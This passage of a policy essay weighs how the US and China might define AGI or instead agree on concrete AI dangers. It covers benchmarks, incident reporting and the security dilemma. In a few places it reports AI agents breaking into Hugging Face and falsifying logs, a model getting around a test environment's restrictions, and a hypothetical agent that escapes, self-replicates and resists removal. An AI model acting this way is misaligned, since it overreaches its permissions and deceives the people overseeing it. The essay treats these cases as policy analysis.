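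The two teams also disagree about tools, which matters more for current systems. Many chatbots look facts up in a search engine, or keep a long record of earlier work in view because they lack a lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a weakness and create a false impression of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and people will use the complete product. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. A model that remembers last week's conversation only because software saved it to a file could therefore pass Burnell and colleagues' memory test but fail the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

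### Measuring how fast a system learns

The French computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He thinks that tests of existing skills fail to measure this, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that should be new to the test-taker.

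The current version, ARC-AGI-3, is the set of games without instructions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played in September. It measures efficiency by counting moves. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the number of moves a person needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared. If a person needs 20 moves and the AI needs 40, the AI scores (20 ÷ 40)² = 25%. Using fewer moves than the person earns nothing extra. The squaring further lowers the scores of systems that try every possibility until something works.

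When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and the best models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 needed a special test set-up to reach that score.

The foundation and OpenAI had already argued in July about how models should be tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI reran the test with two settings that let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material, and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's own post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), reports a tripling, but these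 two scores differ almost fivefold, so they may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that companies could not use software built for the benchmark, but could use general settings available to all their customers if they reported the settings and the cost.

Counting moves also leaves out much of what efficiency usually means, including cost. Astra's best run in the standard set-up cost about $26,000. The foundation paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At those rates, a person who completed all 135 games in the benchmark would cost about $2,400. Astra learned in fewer moves than most successful players, but it cost more than they did.

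It is also hard to know whether a puzzle is really new to a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record in July, to 30.2%. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on games that combined rules in unfamiliar ways. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

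An official comparing the United States with China would reach different conclusions depending on the test. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 78.1% on the older ARC-AGI-2, not very far behind GPT-6.2's 95.8%, but on ARC-AGI-3 it scored 5.8% against 100%. On Witness, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was statistically level with Opus 5. DeepSeek's Flash model may not be China's best, and the foundation's table gives no ARC-AGI-3 score for Kimi K3, so the gap on ARC-AGI-3 could partly reflect which models the foundation tested and how.

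The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7%, but it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Governments could therefore use such a test only to agree that a system is not yet AGI.

### Measuring AGI by its economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because governments care about AGI largely for its possible effects on economies and armies. It also avoids arguments about whether a machine remembers or reasons the way a person does.

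It is hard to decide what counts as "most" work and when a system has outperformed people at it. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a simpler test, under which AI would count as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

Morris and colleagues point out that economic measures based on how people use AI lag behind what it can do, and that the value of a task varies with time and place. A system could outperform people at most of the valuable work in an economy dominated by office jobs before it did so in one with more factories, so the same system might count as AGI in the United States but not in China. A secret military system would not appear in sales figures at all. The economic definition is probably the least useful one for a government that wants advance warning, even if it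 comes closest to what that government cares about.

### The argument that AGI is already here

In a *Nature* article, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks offer a way to judge AGI without a pass mark. They start from the common view that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They then look for evidence at three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and his colleagues conclude that current models meet the first two levels, and that this is more than anyone requires of a person to call them intelligent.

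They also reject several extra requirements. People have false memories, so errors can't rule out intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so a system doesn't need to be able to move. They argue that it doesn't need goals of its own, because an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent.

Some critics reply that good answers are not enough to show intelligence. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a table that lists a suitable answer to every possible question. A machine that looked up answers in the table would behave intelligently, but the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the table. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism,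 a theory of mind that judges a system by what it does.

This objection may be philosophically sound, but it should not matter much to a defence ministry, because a look-up table that could break into a power grid would be as dangerous as a mind that could do the same.

The objection about reliability is more relevant to governments. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant dependable performance in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on known tests don't establish. They cite an experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. An AI adviser that did this in a crisis could do real harm. Marcus also signed the 2025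 definition, under which GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI.

Some of their other evidence is now dated. They wrote that AI's successes on open mathematical problems mostly came from rapidly recombining known techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known and long-standing problem about networks.

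Other critics think the authors changed the question. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, complains that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, notes that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it a human-centred bias to include control of the body in the definition.

The *Nature* article concedes that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". Blood alcohol limits are arbitrary too, and they work tolerably well. An arbitrary threshold can still settle disputes if the parties accept it before they know who will fall on which side. The article offers no such threshold, so two governments could both read it carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

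### Different verdicts on one system

The table below applies the definitions to GPT-6 Astra. The verdicts are inferences from published results, except where the table gives a judgement by the people behind a definition.

| Definition | What a system has to do | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten domains | Unknown: no official score |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI ("competent") | Beat the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Unknown: the 2025 rating of "emerging" predates Astra |
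| Burnell and colleagues | Beat the median adult in all ten faculties | Unknown: some of the tests do not exist |
| ARC Prize | Learn any human skill as efficiently as a person | No, in the foundation's own judgement |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Probably not: 80% success only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes |
| Chen and co-authors | Show the breadth and depth of an individual person | Yes: they said so of earlier models |
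| The congressional commission | Surpass the sharpest minds at every task | No |

Astra is one of the most closely studied AI systems in the world, yet three of the seven verdicts are missing because nobody has published the necessary results. Part of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived therefore comes from missing test results, and governments or foundations could reduce it by paying for more tests. More testing would not reconcile Chen and his co-authors with the commission, because they compare Astra with different people and could still disagree if they accepted all of its scores.

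### What a government would need besides a good test

A treaty would have to name a tester. The 2025 definition lets anyone grade the models, so each government might trust only its own graders. ARC Prize comes closer to what a treaty would need, because one body applies published rules to secret puzzles. But it is an American foundation, and Beijing would have to trust puzzles it could not inspect. If the foundation showed them to Chinese officials, Chinese developers might train on them, and American developers could do the same if Washington saw them. Joint testing by the two countries might ease this problem, but the testers would still have to keep the questions from the people who build the models.

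The parties would also need a rule for changing the test. ARC Prize is already on its third version, has changed the human standard for its games, and since September has reported results from two set-ups. Each change had a sensible reason, but between rivals, a change made just after one side's model had passed would look like cheating. The rule would have to specify who may change the test, how much notice they must give, and whether earlier verdicts still stand. Otherwise a change to the test could alter whether a model counts as AGI, even if the model stayed the same.

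The hardest part would be giving each government a reason to accept a result it disliked. A country might face new restrictions or a rival's preventive attack if its model passed, and might feel humiliated or start a crash programme to catch up if it failed. OpenAI's quarrel with ARC Prize had much lower stakes, yet the company still reran the test under its own conditions and published the higher number. That dispute ended fairly well because both sides wanted the public to take the results seriously and the foundation could publish both scores, whereas a treaty that required action above a certain threshold would have to use one of them.

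Some critics doubt that any score could settle whether a system is AGI, because they think the disagreement is really about values. Even if they are wrong, an AGI test would be harder to enforce than a drink-driving test. Drivers accept the breath test because the police and the courts can punish them for refusing. Nobody can do that to Washington or Beijing, so each would have to gain something from the test, such as the right to see how the other's best models scored.

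## The view that states should agree on dangers, not on AGI

Some disputes over what a word means can't be settled by new facts. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described such disputes in a 1956 essay on "essentially contested concepts", which he thought included art and democracy. He imagined a sports championship that goes to the team that plays the game best, not the one with the most points. Each team has its own style, and its supporters insist that this is how the game should be played. Rival supporters can agree about everything that happened in the matches and still name different champions.

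If AGI is a concept of this kind, the United States and China could share every test result and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. They might do better to stop trying to agree on what the word means and agree on particular dangers, such as an AI agent that breaks into another country's computers.

### Why evidence may not settle the word

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper by the business researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones, finds that the word "intelligence", and therefore "general intelligence", meets several of Gallie's conditions. People use the word to praise as well as to describe. It covers many abilities, which people rank differently, and new cases keep changing what they count as intelligence. Rival parties also know that others use the word differently, and exploit this. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of the conditions, one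 of which is that every side accepts an original example. The human mind might be that example, but researchers disagree about which parts of it a machine has to match.

In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sort published definitions of AGI and argue that choices which look technical are also social and political. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work", for instance, seems to leave out most of what people do at home for their children and parents, because it is unpaid. Negotiators would face the same kind of choice, because no test result could show whether surpassing the smartest people is a better goal than being useful in industry.

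In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test showed unmistakably that the weapon worked. They argue that no AI capability would have such sudden effects, because businesses and governments take years or decades to put a new technology to use. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give policymakers nothing to act on.

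This argument is more convincing about economic growth than about computer attacks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The agents didn't need years of adoption to cause trouble. Still, people could see that something had gone badly wrong without deciding whether the agents were AGI.

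The claim that evidence can never settle what counts as AGI is probably too strong. A system that beat the best person at every mental task would satisfy almost every definition in use, and most people would stop arguing. The disputes are worst when a system meets some definitions and fails others, as AI does now. An agreement reached only after a system had surpassed people at everything would come too late to warn anyone.

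### One claim under six definitions

Aguilera Briones also offers a procedure, DAF-AGI, for judging whether a definition of AGI could settle public disputes. It sorts definitions into five families by what they count as success, and adds the position of critics who refuse to set any threshold. It then rates an example of each on five criteria. A definition does well if it gives a test whose result competent people would accept, requires breadth across tasks fixed in advance, states whether the system must act on its own, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps its meaning over time.

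The paper applies these definitions to the common argument that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks.

| What counts as success | Example | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is current AI already AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | A composite written for the paper | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
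| Replacing paid work | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Place on a scale | DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Matching human abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficient learning | Chollet's definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| No threshold | Critics who stress values | Low | – | – | – | – | No answer |

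The argument succeeds under only one family of definitions. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, this family compares the system with a well-educated adult, but it doesn't require the system to match that adult in every domain. Someone who hears that a system is "better than an educated adult" may not notice that the speaker chose the tasks used for the comparison.

The ratings deserve less trust. Aguilera Briones picked the definitions, wrote out the argument and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. The one definition under which the argument succeeds is a composite that no single person or company had put forward, so it was an easy target. Aguilera Briones rates the test by Hendrycks and colleagues "high" for clarity, although Hendrycks and colleagues allow for different graders reaching different scores. The evidence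 also dates from 2024 and 2025. Aguilera Briones counts the best competition entry's score of 24% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as evidence against the argument, but GPT-6.2 now solves nearly all of them.

DAF-AGI also includes an audit, which produces no rating. The audit covers who wrote a definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, who can check or appeal the verdict, and who may change the rules. Its most useful case is the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI reportedly made the initial decision. In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify that decision. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, and the remaining payments no longer depend on any technological milestone.

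The companies did not explain why. But they had good lawyers and strong reasons to cooperate, and they still rewrote their arrangements for AGI twice within seven years and ended up relying on the term much less. Washington and Beijing would begin with much less trust than these business partners had.

### How much the wording matters

Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would reach human level, using two related definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" meant the same for every occupation. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines should meet both definitions at about the same time. But the median forecast was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second.

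In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. This can't be the whole explanation, because the survey told people to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. People may have thought of more obstacles when they read "occupation" than when they read "task". Sarma and colleagues note that, even with a single definition, the way a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

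The researchers gave both dates in 2023, so they are poor guides to the future, but the gap between them is still instructive. If an American agency had planned around the first date and a Chinese ministry around the second, both could have cited the same experts while preparing for events two generations apart.

Agreeing on one definition would remove only part of this disagreement. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. They trace the disagreement to how far current methods can go, how suddenly AI's abilities will grow, and how fast the results will spread through society, none of which depends on what "AGI" means.

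That finding is a judgement based on a review of the field, not an experiment, and language models wrote most of the paper's first draft, with researchers directing, checking and revising it. But the finding is plausible, and discouraging for diplomats. If colleagues who share an office and a data set can't agree, intelligence analysts in rival capitals, who have different secret information and different fears, probably won't either.

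Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to choose concrete triggers for rethinking their plans. Two such triggers would be an AI system that completes weeks-long software projects by itself and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. Officials could act on either without first deciding whether AGI had arrived.

### What states could agree on instead

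Liu Chong proposed a version of this approach for the United States and China in September 2026. Liu works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. Liu calls for shared terms for dangerous autonomy, for security incidents and for when to slow down training, and prefers a series of response levels to one fixed red line.

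States could respond to a dangerous AI agent without deciding whether it was an AGI. Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment in a Chinese laboratory. At the lowest level, the laboratory would fix the fault and tell its own government. If the agent reached a computer in the United States, Beijing would notify Washington. If it copied itself and resisted removal, both governments would tell developers to stop training similar models until engineers understood what had happened.

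Levels have an advantage over a single threshold when the evidence is poor. A false alarm at the lowest level does little harm, so officials can respond to weak signs without overreacting. With a single threshold, they have to choose between doing nothing and declaring a crisis, and many would probably do nothing until they were certain.

In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li Yan, another CICIR researcher, treats uncertainty about AGI as a reason for the two countries to talk. Li writes that nobody can yet say whether large language models lead to AGI, but that some of the risks are already here. Li suggests that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together.

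The best precedent is the November 2024 affirmation by Xi and President Joe Biden that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) describes this as a clear red line. It is clear because it specifies a decision and who must make it, so it applies in the same way however capable the AI is. It led to little else, though. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that the two governments' AI dialogue stalled soon afterwards, when the Trump administration took office.

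Trump and Xi may since have extended the idea. According to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the two met in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they had agreed people should stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting adds little. This wording covers far more than the nuclear statement but requires less, since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved in some sense.

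A narrow subject does not guarantee agreement either. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries declined to join an international declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

Unofficial talks show how slowly shared terms develop. Experts from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have met since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). At the Munich round in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and then gave their own definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks(Part I)* (2025).

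After more than five years, the experts were exchanging definitions rather than signing joint ones. That is modest progress for people who had no treaty to negotiate, but it avoids the risk of both sides using a shared phrase like "strategic stability" to mean different things.

### Red lines and company thresholds

Scientists have gone further than diplomats. In 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and recommended red lines for AI. Their statement said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or unduly increase its own power. It also said that no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out on its own a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or comparable harm. Finally, it said that no system should be able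 to consistently mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things.

The Beijing statement's red lines mostly prohibit particular acts and abilities, so a system could cross one while being poor at everything else. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed a later open letter that called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. Because the letter would prohibit a level of ability, a government would have to define that level before it could enforce the ban.

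AI companies set similar thresholds in their safety frameworks, which describe what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set one threshold for models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A much higher threshold was for AI that sped up research so much that a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024. When a model crosses a threshold, the company must usually add stronger safeguards, whereas the scientists proposed lines that should never be crossed. The companies' approach is therefore closer to Liu Chong's response levels, and probably easier for a government to accept, because it doesn't require anyone to give up a technology permanently.

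The weakness of these danger thresholds is that OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether their own models have crossed them, even though they want to release those models. The DAF-AGI audit found that OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions with advice from an internal safety group, while Anthropic publishes risk reports and a record of changes and says it hopes for independent outside review. Neither government would be likely to accept such self-assessment from the other's companies.

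### Whether dangers are easier to define

"Dangerous autonomy" could prove as contested as AGI. Calling a technology dangerous is also a judgement, and people who benefit from the technology tend to find it less dangerous than their rivals do.

Recent incidents show how hard the Beijing red lines would be to apply. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack, but lawyers could dispute whether the losses were "serious". Those agents also falsified logs, which is deception, though perhaps not the "consistent" deception that the scientists had in mind. Chinese models raise similar questions. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully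 self-training". If Zhipu's managers approve that plan, they can say that the model improved itself with human approval, while critics will say that the red line was meant to prevent exactly this.

American experts disagree even about which incidents one government should report to the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a report was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that quietly copied files from a Chinese university would meet Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's.

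Agreement on when to slow training looks the furthest off of Liu Chong's three terms. Xi has warned about losing control of AI, but the Carnegie scholar Leia Wang says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that his government regards calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy". Two months later he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, and Trump did not say what the guardrails would be.

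The two governments would also write different lists of dangers. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, puts first the danger that "hostile forces" might use AI to spread rumours and turn public opinion against the state, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He also warns about countries that cite national security to restrict technology exports. Li Yan wants boundaries on competition too, but one of them is that neither country should cut the other's supply chains. Many American officials see export controls on chips as a way to keep AI safe, while Chinese officials see them as one of the dangers.

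Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that apparent agreement about risk hides this kind of rivalry, because countries and companies promote whichever account of the danger suits them. Qi Haotian of Peking University makes the related point in *超越二元论* (2025) that if two parties disagree about how serious a risk is, the less worried one will be less willing to cooperate or take precautions.

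Supporters of the narrower approach can fairly reply that the lists need not match, because an agreement needs only a few shared items. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree about AI's risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Bessent found one shared item in May 2026 when he proposed a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Neither government has to admit that it is dangerous itself to sign such a protocol. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, likewise find that talks between the two countries last when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both.

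Disputes about acts are also easier to settle than disputes about general intelligence, at least in principle. A hospital may have records that show whether an agent entered its network, but no computer log could show that a machine had become generally intelligent. Checking another country's account of an act would still be difficult, but investigators would know what to look for.

Vague thresholds can work too, if the parties agree to be cautious when they are unsure. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons, though it had not established that it had. Aguilera Briones points out that false alarms are acceptable when a definition is meant to trigger precautions, but not when it is meant to settle who has built AGI. But Anthropic was choosing precautions for itself,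 and a government would be much slower to restrict its own laboratories on suspicion alone, especially a rival's suspicion. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* accordingly puts red lines at the end of a gradual process of building trust, after the two sides have shared research on how to assess the risks.

### A leap that no list foresees

AGI is worrying partly because a general system could do things nobody thought to test, and a list of known dangers may miss these. Suppose the two countries agreed on thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. A new model could stay below all of them, so that officials reported no breach, and still be so good at planning, persuasion and engineering that it changed the balance of power within a year.

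China's regulators have tried to deal with part of this problem. Their September 2025 AI safety framework says that AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, The Straits Times reports. Governments can therefore add such a leap to the list of dangers. But they would then have to say how large a leap counts, in which abilities and by whose test, which would raise most of the same disagreements as defining AGI.

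It might be easier to watch for AI that takes over AI research, a likely cause of such a leap. RAND's researchers and OpenAI both chose this as a threshold. A figure such as "half of AI research" is at least narrower than general intelligence, although two laboratories could easily count it differently.

Better thresholds won't solve a harder problem, which is that a state may fear a rival's AGI even if it works as intended. The American commission that called for a crash programme feared Chinese success more than an accident. A Chinese AGI that obeyed its makers, attacked nobody and never left its data centre would cross none of the scientists' red lines, but the commission wanted the United States to build such a system first. Chinese officials could fear an obedient American AGI for the same reason.

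Agreements about dangers could still help two rivals avoid a disaster neither wants while they compete. They would do less to calm a government that mainly fears losing the competition, and some could even alarm it. If Beijing kept a safety promise by reporting that AI now did more than half of its laboratories' research, it would also be telling Washington that China might be about to pull ahead.

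## The view that uncertainty about AGI is the main cause of danger

In an essay in a 2025 collection she wrote with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that rival states would be safer if AGI came sooner and everyone could watch it coming. She thinks guessing about a rival's progress is more dangerous than knowing about it. For example, American officials might panic if China told them that AI was now doing most of the research in its laboratories, but if China said nothing, they would have to guess, and they might guess something worse.

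### The years before AGI

Kreps starts from the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that new technologies can make it worse, because a state often can't tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack. Officials then assume the worst, and each side may fear that if it waits, it will face a stronger enemy.

Such guessing is harder to avoid with AI. Cold War analysts could count missiles, but AI progress depends on data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily inspect. Companies also do most of the leading work on their own timetables, so a government may mistake a commercial decision by a company in a rival state for a move by that state.

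Kreps concludes that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states expect AGI but don't know who is close to it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She wants states to get through the zone quickly because the longer it lasts, the more chances there are for a mistake.

This argument depends on how much racing raises the yearly risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each year in the zone carries a 2% chance of a serious miscalculation. If a hurried year is no more dangerous than a slow one, the chance of at least one miscalculation is about 33% over 20 years but only about 4% over two. If racing raised the yearly chance to 20%, the risk over two years would be 36%, slightly worse than over 20 slow years. Nobody has measured how much danger racing adds, but Miles Brundage,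 in the same collection, thinks it adds a great deal.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. She defines it as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across several cognitive fields. She imagines governments using it to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Governments and companies would each run their own simulations but follow common rules for inputs and outputs. If both sides' systems gave similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

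Today's AI gives some reason for doubt. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model that spring to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. This is only one case, and a language model that drafts reports is not the forecasting system Kreps has in mind. She also expects false outputs to become rarer, but here one false output that people believed was enough to prompt military preparations.

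Her plan would also need people to understand how the AI behaves in a crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. They say nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in such games.

### What current forecasts leave of the argument

Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, or between about 2040 and 2055, although she allowed that systems with some of its properties might arrive sooner. The other contributors to the collection expected it earlier. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assumed the early to mid-2030s, and Karl Mueller thought it would not appear before the 2030s. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A year after the collection came out,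 the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI were saying that AGI had arrived or nearly arrived.

Racing through the pre-AGI zone could remove many dangerous years if the zone were going to last for decades. If it has only a year or two left, racing still brings most of its dangers but very little benefit, so Kreps's case for speed is much weaker than when she made it. Her case for visibility is stronger, because governments have less time to discover that they have guessed wrong.

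The zone also might not end when AGI arrived. If two governments disagreed about a system as people did about GPT-6 Astra, one might think the ambiguous period was over while the other thought AGI was still years away.

Kreps also assumes moderate transparency, in which rivals could see published test results, the scale of training and some facts about each model, but not the code or the training data. She admits that a state that discloses this much while its rival hides everything could put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. To address this, she proposes small steps that each side can check.

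Events since then have only partly supported this assumption. Companies publish many scores, but OpenAI credited its proposed Navier–Stokes proof to a stronger model that it had not released. Public results can therefore lag behind what a laboratory has. Racing may also make companies and governments more secretive. States would then have the speed that Kreps recommends without the visibility that was supposed to make it safe.

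### How hidden information can lead to war

Kreps's claim that uncertainty causes conflict has a well-known theoretical basis. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon, who also wrote for the AGI collection, asked why states ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides should usually be able to find a settlement they prefer to fighting.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10), so both would do at least as well under any division that gave each side 40 or more.

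Now suppose one of them secretly builds an AI system that raises its chance of winning to 80%. War is now worth 70 to that state, so it will not accept less. Its rival knows nothing about the system and still insists on at least 40. Together they want at least 110, but there is only 100 to divide. In general, this kind of war becomes possible when the two sides' estimates of one state's chance of winning differ by more than the total cost of fighting.

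The stronger state could try to avoid the war by announcing what it has. But a weaker state would make the same claim to get better terms, so the rival has good reason not to believe the announcement. Proving the claim might mean showing how the system works, which could help the rival copy it or defend against it. Fearon's explanation requires both that a state has private information and that it has an incentive to misrepresent it.

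In Fearon's model, rational leaders who shared all their information would agree about who was likely to win. But RAND's review of AGI forecasts found that AI experts often disagree even when they look at the same data. Sharing information about AGI would still help, but probably less than the model implies.

Fearon also describes a cause of preventive war that openness would not remove. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a declining rival may attack while it still can, even if both know exactly how strong the other is. If American officials learned for certain that China was a year away from a decisive advantage, they might become more likely to attack. Kreps's argument therefore applies better to crises that begin with a misread signal than to deliberate preventive attacks.

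### What leaders believe a rival is about to gain

Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, concentrates on preventive attack in his essay for the same collection. He says the AI race will cause a war only if leaders acquire a reason to attack and deterrence then fails to stop them. In both cases, leaders' expectations of what AGI will do matter more than how fast it is approaching or what it can really do.

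According to *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper discussed in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if they also expect rapid change and think the first country to get AGI will keep its lead.

Chinese leaders may not hold these beliefs. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let American companies build AGI first and then copy it, hoping to put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system that belonged to a private laboratory. An American official who assumed that Beijing shared Silicon Valley's view of AGI could then fear an attack that nobody was planning.

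A simple rule, with invented numbers, shows how much can depend on a belief. Suppose a state attacks when

**believed chance that the rival gains a decisive lead × loss from that lead > cost of attacking**

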